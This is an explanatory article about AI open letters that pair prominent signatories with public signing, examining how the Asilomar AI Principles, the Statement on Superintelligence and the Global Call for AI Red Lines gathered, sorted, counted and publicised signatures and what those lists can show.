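# AI open letters that combine prominent signatories with public signing

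## What a hybrid statement is and what its signatures can show

A hybrid statement is a public statement that displays chosen prominent signers and also accepts signatures from a wider group. Several of the best-known open letters about artificial intelligence (AI) take this form. An organisation writes a short text, privately persuades some scientists, politicians or celebrities to sign it, publishes it with their names, and lets other people sign through a form on the web page. Newspapers report the famous names, and the signature count on the page may keep rising for months.

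A hybrid statement combines two simpler forms, the petition and the open letter. OpenLetter.earth, a site that hosts such letters, distinguishes them by purpose: petitions are meant to gather as many signers as possible, and open letters to gather signers relevant to the topic. In the strictest kind of open letter, only invited people may sign. The philosopher Bertrand Russell assembled such a list in 1955 for a manifesto warning against nuclear war. McMaster University's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* records that he had asked Albert Einstein about recruiting "six men of the very highest scientific repute". The manifesto carried eleven names, nine of them Nobel laureates. The World Peace Council's Stockholm Appeal of 1950, a petition demanding an absolute ban on nuclear weapons, also had many well-known signers, but anyone could join them, and the reported total reached 273,470,566. That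 figure included the entire adult population of the Soviet Union, so it is hard to treat it as a count of individual decisions to sign.

A hybrid statement is meant to combine the authority of prominent signatories with the large numbers that public signing can bring. It isn't clear that combining them provides both benefits. The prominent names might make the other signatures more credible, or the other signatures might make it harder to see how many signatories know the subject.

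### The three main cases

The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), from the US nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI), grew out of a conference the institute held that January. The document calls for AI's further development to follow 23 principles, on matters from research funding and privacy to the control of self-improving systems.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

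The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025. The call urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on AI red lines, which are prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that hold under any circumstances.

The cases differ in who may sign. Anyone can fill in FLI's two forms, whatever their expertise or standing, so both count as public signing. The Red Lines call is a borderline case because people unknown to the organisers can apply, but signing is restricted to people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement".

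### How organisers build one

Organisers write the text before collecting signatures, with particular signers in mind. Russell wanted scientists from both sides of the Cold War to sign his manifesto, so he drafted it to be palatable in both camps, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. In the forum discussion under *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, one of the organisers explained that centring the message on extinction would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The team wrote instead about losing meaningful human control, which advisers and early signers had said policymakers would find more concrete. That seems a sensible compromise for a campaign aimed at governments, but it means that a former president who signed was agreeing to a text already adapted to attract such signers, so the signature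 doesn't show what that president thinks about extinction.

At Asilomar, the future signers did some of the drafting. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the institute distilled a first list of principles from existing reports, surveyed attendees before they arrived, had small groups rework the wording at the conference, and then polled everyone on each version of each principle.

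Organisers next gather the launch list, the signatures collected privately before publication. In 2023 FLI published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. According to *Why They're Worried* (2023), which surveyed the letter's earliest signers, FLI had personally asked the first few hundred. The order in which people are asked also matters. Russell went to Einstein first because he expected other scientists to sign more readily behind the most famous one. According to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*, Russell heard of Einstein's death on a flight to Paris and thought the plan was finished, then found Einstein's letter of agreement waiting at his hotel. Signatures gathered this way are not independent, since some later signers are partly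 trusting the earlier ones. Gathering them is also slow. Some of the Red Lines team expected to finish within ten days of the AI summit in France. The organiser who recalled this had allowed more time, but still underestimated by an order of magnitude.

Organisers then look for an occasion to publish. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Red Lines call at a high-level UN meeting, with more than 200 people and 70 organisations already supporting it, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Headline signers are the people whose names organisers put first on the page and in the press release. Their names can also appear in news headlines, as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), published the day that statement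 launched.

Vetting means the checks organisers make before they publish a signature. The Future of Life Institute uses email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. It marks a signature "verified" only after direct contact with the signer or a public declaration online. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the US nonprofit behind a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, confirmed its signers by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. These checks establish that a real person meant to sign, but they don't test whether the person knows anything about AI. Mistakes can happen even with eleven names, as when Russell's first release accidentally left out the physicist Max Born.

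Organisers may also sort the names into groups, called signer categories. Asilomar has two, "AI/Robotics researchers" and everyone else. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* labels each name. It lists Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, under "AI Scientists" and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, under "Other Notable Figures".

The figures readers see depend on how the organisers count. FLI displays a single signature total for the superintelligence statement, which at one point was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, a campaigning organisation that runs mass online petitions. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025), a forum user who shared the statement on launch day, guessed that Ekō checked its signers less strictly. The Red Lines organisers display separate counts without a combined total: more than 300 prominent figures, more than 90 organisations,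 11 former heads of state and ministers, and 15 recipients of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour).

### Which signers bear on which claim

Organisers want a list of names to persuade readers of something more than that these people signed. FLI says it wants the superintelligence statement to establish "common knowledge" that more and more experts and well-known people are against rushing ahead. Their opposition is common knowledge when each of them knows that the others share it, and knows that the others know this too. That could make it easier to speak up, but it doesn't settle what exactly everyone is supposed to learn from the list. Readers could learn at least three things, and different signers matter for each.

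A list of signatures can show that some informed people hold the view. Only signers with relevant knowledge count towards this, so ten thousand signatures from the public add nothing. A handful of informed signers may be enough, because the claim is only that such people exist. The signatures of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, are enough to show that some serious AI researchers want superintelligence stopped for now.

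Which knowledge is relevant depends on the request. A commenter on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* objected that winning a Nobel prize or serving as head of state does not make someone knowledgeable about the subject. That is right about how AI systems behave. But the organisers are also asking for a treaty, and one signatory, Ahmet Üzümcü, used to direct the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. He presumably knows more about enforcing treaties than most AI researchers do.

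Even an expert's signature doesn't show which parts of a statement the signer agrees with, or how strongly. *Why They're Worried* takes it as obvious that the early signers of the pause letter did not agree with every line of it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the Asilomar principles and said he agreed with the one against assuming upper limits on future AI. But in an interview published by the Future of Life Institute, he added that the principle "bothers me" because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He also said that job loss was a much bigger worry. Readers could not have learned this from the list of names. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* points out that signers of the superintelligence statement can now explain themselves in 600 characters beside their names. If they leave the box empty, readers can tell that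 they accept the request but not why.

A list can also show that the view crosses political or professional lines, provided readers already know where some of the signers stand. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* emphasizes that Steve Bannon, the right-wing media figure, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed the same letter. Two such names are enough to show that the view isn't confined to one camp, but not that the camps agree. FLI comes close to claiming agreement when it treats the signers as a sign that Left and Right are aligning. The polling in the same newsletter is better evidence of agreement, though on a much milder proposal. Nearly 70% of US voters, and 70% of Republicans, called oversight of AI companies extremely or very important. Signatures from members of the public don't help show that the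 view crosses these lines unless the form records the signers' party or job.

The remaining claim, that many members of the public share the view, depends on the signature total and requires public signing. The Red Lines organisers can't support it with their list because they don't accept signatures from the general public. FLI is better placed to make the claim, since its counter for the superintelligence statement later reached 134,015, which is enough to justify "many" but not "most".

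### The missing denominator

All these lists record who signed, but not whom the organisers asked, who refused, or how many people could have signed. Readers therefore cannot work out from the lists alone what share of a group agrees.

Suppose 200 people in a field of 10,000 sign a letter. If they all meant it, at least 2% of the field agrees. The true figure could be close to 100%, because the signatures don't show how many of the other 9,800 object, never saw the letter, or agree but don't sign things. Knowing that the organisers had approached 210 people would be of limited help, because organisers tend to approach people they expect to sign. With a public form, there is no definite set of people who had the chance to sign.

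Russell's papers are a rare record of what the Russell–Einstein Manifesto's published list of eleven signatories leaves out. In April 1955 he sent Einstein the names of fifteen more prospective signers. Five of them signed, according to McMaster University. Niels Bohr, Otto Hahn and Wolfgang Pauli were among the ten who did not. It isn't clear that Russell asked all ten, but some scientists he did invite declined, and a few of those publicly criticized the manifesto.

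Absences are hard to interpret for the same reason. Futurism's *Steves Unite* treats Sam Altman's absence from the superintelligence statement as striking, given that he had signed earlier letters about AI risk. But the list doesn't show whether he refused, ignored an invitation or never received one.

Creationists in the United States have long collected the names of scientists who doubt evolution. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution, replied with a well-known joke, a list of scientists who accept evolution and are named Steve. Branch writes in *Project Steve* that NCSE could easily have gathered thousands of names without the restriction, but did not want to suggest that the longer list wins. The list can also be used to estimate how many scientists would sign without the restriction. About 1% of Americans are named Steve or a cognate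 such as Stephanie or Esteban, so each signer stands for roughly a hundred potential ones, and NCSE's *Project Steve* (2025) scales 1,500 Steves up to at least 150,000 scientists. This works because a person's first name is unrelated to their opinion of evolution, and because anyone can look up how common the name is. The AI letters don't select signers by any comparable trait. Being famous, or being someone FLI thinks to write to, may well be associated with a particular opinion of AI. The 150,000 is still a number of supporters, and NCSE would need to know how many scientists there are to turn it into a share.

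At least 90% of participants at the Asilomar conference supported each of the 23 principles. Unlike the signature count, this figure is a share of a definite group. But FLI had brought that group together, so the 90% is weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

A poll can measure the general public's views in a way that signatures can't, because the pollster decides whom to ask before knowing the answers and counts the people who say no. FLI released a national US poll alongside the superintelligence statement. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which FLI's website now dates to March 2026, reports that 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.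 In the same release, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. If that figure is everyone outside the 5%, it counts people with no opinion as opponents.

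## Two lists under one text: the Asilomar AI Principles

Organisers who let anyone sign can still list the specialists separately, so that readers can see how many signers work in the field. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did this eighteen months before the Asilomar conference, with a letter it helped to organise in July 2015. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) calls for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. It also states that most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons and don't want others to tarnish their field by doing so. A researcher's signature is some evidence for that statement, while anyone else's can only show support for the ban, so it made sense to keep two lists, under the headings "AI/Robotics Researchers" and "Other Endorsers".

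On 29 July, the day after the launch, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that more than 1,700 researchers and more than 11,000 others had signed. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, a copy of the letter, has 2,274 researchers among 15,178 signers, with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell at the top of the researcher list. A copy from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that wants autonomous weapons banned, has 2,981 researchers among 20,171 signers. Researchers made up about 15% of the signers in both copies, although the letter was written in the name of AI researchers.

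Journalists sometimes counted other signatories as researchers. Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, reported that more than 1,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed, "including visionaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking", though Musk ran a car company and a rocket company and Hawking was a physicist. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), much of the media attention went to well-known signatories like these. An update there says 3,037 researchers had signed by 15 January 2016. FLI's page for the letter now shows a total of 34,378 signatures, and the sentence introducing the two lists gives no numbers.

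### Drafting the 23 principles

The Asilomar conference was one of the Future of Life Institute's "invite-only conferences". About 150 people attended, according to IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director was among them. Attendees included Musk, Demis Hassabis, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Lin, a philosopher who attended, said he had also met people from outside the usual AI conversation, such as the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the civil liberties lawyer Anthony Romero and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. So the group that settled the text was itself a mix of AI researchers and others.

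Attendees corrected FLI's draft and also added to it. They suggested extra principles in the advance survey, and small groups at the conference proposed several more. The groups wrote competing versions of some principles, and the organisers used the final survey to choose between them.

The Future of Life Institute presents the 90% support for each principle as a result of that survey. Gizmodo, a technology news site, described it as a rule under which the organisers accepted a principle only if at least 90% of attendees agreed with it. The two accounts are compatible, but FLI's doesn't give the number of proposals that failed or the exact level of support for each adopted principle, so readers can't tell a principle that everyone accepted from one that barely passed. It also doesn't separate the researchers' answers from everyone else's.

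With a threshold this high, sixteen people could block a principle if all 150 answered. That favours wording that hardly anyone minds, and some of the principles read that way. When Conn asked Lin about the one saying that AI systems should be safe and secure, he replied, "Who can object to the safety one?" Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, defended the vagueness of "beneficial intelligence" to Gizmodo. He hoped people would interpret it in many ways, as long as developers were thinking about the consequences of their tools.

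The survey covered the principles one at a time, while the signature form covers all 23 together. The 90% figure therefore also doesn't show what share of attendees would have accepted the complete text, which is what later signers signed. If a different tenth of the attendees had rejected each of ten principles, every principle would still have reached 90%, but nobody would have accepted the whole list. The real dissent was probably much more concentrated than that.

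### Who counts as a researcher

The principles page uses the same two headings as the weapons letter, with researchers listed above other endorsers. Famous people from outside the field therefore appear below the researchers. This is unusual for a hybrid statement, because organisers generally want the most recognisable names at the top.

FLI doesn't define "AI/Robotics researcher" on that page, or say whether signers chose the category or staff assigned it. FLI's current explanation of its checks, which appears with the signatories list in its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), covers whether signatures are genuine and doesn't mention occupations. FLI may well have asked signers to categorize themselves, since that is the easiest way to sort thousands of form entries. If so, the count is of self-described researchers, which is still useful, but less so than a count based on checking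 each person's work.

FLI used the term "AI researcher" loosely elsewhere. Its discussion page for the principles lists fifteen interviews "conducted with AI Researchers", including Lin's, but in that interview Conn addresses him as "a non-AI researcher". Another is with Kay Firth-Butterfield, who ran an AI organisation in Austin and taught law. This suggests that FLI did not apply the distinction very strictly, though it doesn't show that anyone was put on the wrong signature list.

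The boundary between AI researchers and other signatories would be hard to enforce anyway. Lin pointed out that doctors, lawyers and architects have required training and licences, and AI has neither. "Anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer", he said, whether they work at Google or in their mother's basement. An organiser can look up a doctor on a medical register, but there was no equivalent for AI researchers, so even a careful reviewer would have had to decide how to classify statisticians, data scientists and self-taught programmers.

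The "others" category has the opposite problem, because it groups people with very different knowledge. Romero, who led the American Civil Liberties Union and signed the principles, presumably knew more than most roboticists about the ones on liberty, privacy and judicial decisions. Yet a signer like him belongs in the same category as anyone who found the form online. The division picks out roughly the right people for principles about controlling self-improving systems. It works less well for the principle that AI's economic benefits should reach all of humanity, where an economist's signature might count for more than a programmer's.

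### What the two counts add to the total

The earliest reports gave only totals. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported more than 800 signers at the launch in January 2017, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) put the number at more than 1,500 by 31 January. Gizmodo published the first known breakdown soon afterwards, with 880 researchers among nearly 2,300 signers.

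FLI's later counts are undated, but other documents help to date them. A California resolution cites more than 1,200 researchers as of March 2018, which fits the split of 1,200 and 2,342. The next split, 1,273 and 2,541, totals 3,814, and FLI was citing "more than 3,800" signers at the end of August 2018. The last, 1,797 and 3,923, totals 5,720, the number FLI's page displayed in April 2026, though FLI may have reached it well before then.

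| Approximate date | AI/Robotics researchers | Others | Total | Researchers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 880 | about 1,400 | nearly 2,300 | 38% |
| March 2018 | 1,200 | 2,342 | 3,542 | 34% |
| August 2018 | 1,273 | 2,541 | 3,814 | 33% |
| By April 2026 | 1,797 | 3,923 | 5,720 | 31% |

The total of 5,720 doesn't show how many signatories were researchers, but the separate counts show that about 1,800, slightly under a third, signed as researchers. Even if some of them overstated their credentials, support among researchers extended well beyond the 150 people at the conference.

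The researchers' share of signers fell from 38% to 31% because the first 2,300 signers included an unusually large share of researchers. The mixture of new signers hardly changed after that. Subtracting each row from the next shows that researchers made up about 26% of the people who signed between early 2017 and March 2018, 27% of those who signed over the next few months, and 27% of everyone after that. The principles probably spread first through the attendees' professional networks, though the counts can't confirm that.

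Separate counts also make comparisons between statements more accurate. In January 2016 the weapons letter had at least 20,000 signatures, about three and a half times the eventual total for the Asilomar principles, but only 1.7 times as many from researchers. Someone comparing only the totals would greatly overestimate the difference in support within the field.

These benefits depend on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeping the numbers current, and it hasn't. In April 2026 FLI displayed 5,720 signatures at the top of the principles page, while the text further down still gave 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, which leaves 2,178 signatures unaccounted for. A reader who divided 1,200 by 5,720 would conclude that 21% of signers were researchers, when the correct figure was 31%. The date on the page doesn't help, because FLI gives the publication date as 11 August 2017, although people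 had been signing the principles since January.

### Accepting or refusing a finished text

Attendees at Asilomar could propose, rewrite or vote against individual principles, but people who came to the web page afterwards could only sign all 23 or none. Bill Hibbard, who had written about AI safety and ethics and had signed the weapons letter, chose not to sign and published his reasons on 1 February 2017.

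Hibbard (2017) argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that the public should know the purpose and means of every advanced AI system. Two of the principles call for transparency, one when an AI system causes harm and the other when it takes part in a judicial decision, but Hibbard thought this much too narrow. Hibbard also found the principles ambiguous, because they call for AI that respects human values and a healthy society, and people disagree about both. Without transparency, Hibbard argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to settle such questions fairly.

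Hibbard was also worried about persuasion. One principle says that people should be able to access, manage and control the data they generate. Hibbard replied that people still wouldn't know how an AI service uses the data, or whether somebody is paying the service to change their opinions. He answered the objection that openness would help malicious developers by saying that they would still need large amounts of data and computing power, which governments could detect. He added that Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests had shown how a respected company could hide misconduct in secret software.

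Hibbard's other complaint was about who was invited. He had attended FLI's previous conference, in Puerto Rico in 2015, but not Asilomar. In 2016 he had called for this kind of transparency in an article with several co-authors, including the roboticist David Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He wrote that if FLI had invited any of the three, they could have argued for a strong transparency principle.

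That much is true, since the small groups did add new principles. But a transparency principle might not have passed. Hibbard expected many people to object that transparency would sacrifice competitive advantage, and the conference included leaders of companies that had such advantages. Sixteen objectors would have been enough to stop it. Still, if Hibbard had been invited, he could have brought the principle to a vote, and FLI would have had a record of the disagreement even if he lost. Instead, he concluded that signing "indicates acceptance of this omission", and didn't sign.

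Lin signed despite plenty of objections of his own. He told Conn that other groups, including Stanford and the White House, had already published principles, and that FLI had usefully consolidated them in "something like a meta-analysis", which he thought was heading in the right direction. But the principle on catastrophic risks calls for efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", and Lin worried that a tiny probability of an enormous disaster could overwhelm any such calculation. He also thought the principles on beneficial intelligence and shared benefit presupposed consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their results, and so might neglect individual rights.

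Lin and Hibbard seem to have disagreed about what a signature means, and Lin may not have agreed with the text any more than Hibbard did. Lin treated signing as support for the general direction, with the details left for later, while Hibbard treated it as accepting the document with its gaps. Both are reasonable ways to treat a form that has no room for conditions. The "researcher" and "other" categories don't show this difference, because they record signers' occupations and not how they understood the request. FLI's interviews do show it, but only for fifteen people.

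FLI invited the public to discuss the principles online. The discussion doesn't appear to have changed them, since the wording California's legislators copied into their 2018 resolution matches the wording on FLI's page in 2026.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, make a broader version of Hibbard's complaint. They compare the conference with the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, drew up safety guidelines for genetic engineering. In their view, both meetings let the people developing a technology decide which questions mattered, while the public only received the answers. (They put attendance at the AI conference at over 1,000, probably a mistake given the IIIM figure.) Aguirre had told Gizmodo that FLI wanted a very diverse set of participants, but also wanted to base the process on the knowledge of the developers who understood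 the systems.

Aguirre gives a good reason for including AI developers, but it doesn't explain why the text had to be final when they left. Letting thousands of people sign afterwards doesn't answer Blue and Hogan, because signing gave those people no influence over the content. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which took part, described the arrangement accurately at the time, writing that "AI leaders and scholars" had developed and agreed the principles and that over 1,500 people had signed them.

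### How later users described the signers

The most prominent endorsement came from California's legislature. According to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), a record from a site that tracks legislation, the state Assembly passed a resolution on the principles on 25 June 2018 and the Senate followed on 30 August. The two houses expressed support for the principles as "guiding values". FLI announced this more broadly as an endorsement by the "State of California", but acknowledged that it created no enforceable rules.

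The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) cites the signatures as a reason to support the principles. It reproduces all 23 and then states that "more than 1,200 of the world's leading AI researchers" had endorsed them, joined by leaders in government, industry and academia. It counts the researchers separately from the other signatories, which many news reports did not do. But FLI's category was "AI/Robotics researchers", and signatories did not have to be leading researchers to be included. The resolution also omits the number of other signatories, 2,342, and describes them as leaders, although anyone could sign.

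The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names a dozen or so signatories, including Gordon-Levitt, and then adds "more than 3,800 other AI researchers and experts". In FLI's breakdown with the matching total, two thirds of the signatories were counted as "others". Some of these were certainly experts in some field, but FLI had no basis for calling all of them experts, and it had described them more accurately on its own website.

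In the same announcement, FLI added the legislature, which had cited the signers, to its list of endorsers. The resolution shows that politicians were willing to back the principles, but it isn't independent evidence that experts agreed with the principles, because it relies on FLI's count of signers.

The description became grander in 2023, when an analysis of a nearly identical resolution for a California State Assembly committee mentioned the "endorsement of world leaders in government, industry, and academia". The Assembly adopted that resolution by 74 votes to 0, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023), and sent it to the Senate. Earlier that year, FLI had cited the principles in its own letter calling for a pause in AI training, calling them simply "widely-endorsed".

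Critics have not made much use of the split between the lists either. Blue and Hogan consider the principles noteworthy because of their "large number of wealthy and powerful signatories", which fits the famous names better than the several thousand people who signed by filling in a form. Mind Matters (2021), a news and commentary site, attacked the principles as a plan for control by experts. It took the principle on judicial transparency to imply a future "AI systems-Experts-Government Complex", in which people the public will never know design the systems that help to decide court cases. A separate list of 1,797 AI researchers would not reassure a reader with that worry.

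## Choosing the leading names: the Statement on Superintelligence

Eight years after Asilomar, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) put AI scientists, business founders, broadcasters and former officials together at the top of the list of signatories to the Statement on Superintelligence. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would end only when scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep control of it, and when there was also "strong public buy-in".

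The sentence doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, or how anyone would decide that scientists agree. According to TIME, FLI kept the text minimal to attract a broad and diverse set of signatories. A paragraph of context above the request mentions concerns from "human economic obsolescence" and lost civil liberties to national security and extinction, so people could sign with different worries in mind.

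FLI said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of opposition among experts and public figures. The Center for AI Safety had used almost the same wording in 2023 about people who take AI's most severe risks seriously. Suppose twenty legislators each privately oppose building superintelligence soon, but each thinks the others would find that eccentric. None of them speaks, and the silence seems to confirm that they were right to keep quiet. If someone privately told each legislator that the other nineteen agreed, each would know the truth but might still wonder whether the others knew it. A widely reported letter removes that doubt, because everyone who sees it can assume that the others have seen it too. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told TIME that "the beliefs are already there" but people don't feel free to state them.

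This helps explain why FLI wanted famous signatories. A letter can't create common knowledge if nobody hears about it, and Prince Harry attracts more attention than a computer science professor. But the aim groups "experts and public figures" together, so FLI could fully achieve it without people knowing how many of the signatories were experts.

### Who signed first, and who asked them

FLI launched the statement on 22 October 2025 with more than 700 signatories, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). FLI's website dates the launch press release to 27 March 2026, but the release announces the initiative as new "today", and journalists were quoting it in October 2025.

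The best-known AI scientists were Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The national security figures included Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Steve Bannon and the talk radio host Glenn Beck came from conservative media. The faith leaders included the evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Virgin founder Richard Branson were among the business leaders. The entertainers included Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musician will.i.am. FLI described Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, as "digital safety advocates".

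FLI also advertised five Nobel laureates. Besides Hinton, Hardin's release names the physicists Frank Wilczek and John C. Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn, whose organisation, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, won the 2017 peace prize while she led it. The phrase "five Nobel laureates" makes the group sound more expert in AI than it is, because only Hinton's prize was for work on AI. Acemoğlu has studied how automation affects workers, which is relevant to some of the concerns in the context paragraph.

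Less is known about how FLI recruited these people. Its president, Max Tegmark, said he had written to the chief executives of all the major US AI developers without expecting them to sign, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*. The article describes the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to President Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement.

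Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* gives a fuller account of how FLI recruited for a later document, the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. Nguyen reports that about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in New Orleans that January, and that nobody knew who else was coming until they entered the room. Those who agreed to talk said Tegmark had invited them. Randi Weingarten, who leads a large teachers' union, had talked with him a lot over the preceding months. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, had also been invited to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Branson signed both documents, so FLI may have recruited them for the Statement on Superintelligence through similar personal contact, but Nguyen doesn't say so.

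The order of the names favoured expertise more than the selection did. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, lists the ten names that visitors saw first: Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Wozniak, Branson, Bannon, Beck, Rice, Mullen and Joe Crowley, a former Democratic congressman. Three AI scientists came first, followed by two businessmen, two conservatives and three people who had served in or alongside Democratic administrations. Prince Harry and Meghan weren't among the ten. Ammon News' *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* also noted that AI pioneers topped the list on launch day.

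FLI was less careful about this in its press release. The summary under the headline starts with Bengio and Hinton, but the main paragraph of notable signatories starts with Mullen and lists Hinton and Russell only after will.i.am and the Sussexes.

### How journalists rearranged the names

Many news reports did not keep the scientists first. AFP put celebrities ahead of "AI giants", and Fortune's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) put the scientists last. Some headlines featured an odd pairing, as in Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, or led with a single political figure, as in Modern Diplomacy's *Bannon, Tech Icons Join Call to Halt Superintelligent AI Development* (2025). Some outlets did lead with the scientists, including The Daily Beast in *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence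 could trigger human extinction*. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) has no names in its headline but has a photograph of Prince Harry, will.i.am and Bannon underneath.

| News report | Who leads the headline | Who leads the opening | Are AI experts a separate group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | Celebrities | Scientists as a group, but the names are Prince Harry, Branson and Bannon | Yes, in the third paragraph |
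| CBS News | "Big names" | Prince Harry and Meghan | Yes, further down |
| Nolan | Prince Harry | AI scientists | Yes, in the second paragraph |
| Gizmodo | Prince Harry and Bannon | "Public figures" | Yes, but with Wozniak among them |
| Modern Diplomacy | Bannon | Right-wing media figures | No, they are labelled within a mixed list |
| Semafor | Nobody | "Public figures" | No, it names no scientists |
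| The Daily Beast | AI "godfathers" | AI "godfathers" | Yes, in the first sentence |

These seven aren't a random sample of the coverage, but they show how much the headline depended on the editor. The clearest example is a story by Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press, which an Irish news site published as *Harry and Meghan join call for ban on development of AI ‘superintelligence’*. CBS News put nearly the same opening under a headline about "unlikely allies". Local interest mattered too. BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, led with two Canadian scientists in *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*.

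Transformer specializes in AI policy, and it disclosed that its publisher receives money from FLI. Even so, its article *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* doesn't name Bengio, Hinton or Russell. It mentions five Nobel laureates without giving their fields, and describes the public as broadly agreeing with "the celebrity signatories". Someone who read only this article could reasonably conclude that no leading AI researcher had signed.

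Journalists also mixed up the categories, as they had with Musk and Hawking in 2015. Gizmodo put Wozniak, an engineer and entrepreneur, first among the "top computer scientists" who signed. Modern Diplomacy called Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, one of the "tech luminaries". In 2015 journalists could report the number of researchers because FLI had counted them separately. The 2025 press release has no such count, only a selection of names and "hundreds of others".

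So putting scientists first helps people who visit FLI's page, but not those who only see the news. FLI might have received much less coverage without the celebrities. Journalists can still distinguish the scientists from the celebrities when they cover the list. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* introduces Hinton and Bengio as leading figures in the field and explains that they are among its most cited researchers.

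### Why unlikely allies might be persuasive

Supporters thought the mixture of signatories did more than attract attention. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. It noted that critics used to dismiss concern about superintelligence for lacking mainstream support, and took this breadth as a sign that opinions were changing. Tegmark told CBS News that earlier arguments had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds".

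As a report of who is now worried, this is fair. Many people will also take the mixture as a reason to believe that the signatories are right. That argument can be set out as follows:

1. People sometimes sign a statement because it helps their political side, whether or not they think it is correct.
2. A statement rarely helps both sides of a political conflict.
3. Bannon, Beck and Moore are on the opposite side from Rice and Crowley.
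4. So a wish to help their own side probably doesn't explain why all of them signed.
5. If it doesn't, they probably signed because they had good reasons to think the request was right.

If all of this holds, their agreement is better evidence for the request than the same number of signatures from one party.

The third premise is true, and the conservatives' signatures are even more informative than it suggests. The Trump administration was trying to reduce limits on AI development. Transformer points out that a senior White House official had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and that Moore was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. Moore and Bannon were therefore disagreeing with a government they generally supported, which is much harder than disagreeing with opponents, as Rice was. Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies later asked the president, in May 2026,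 to have AI systems vetted before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

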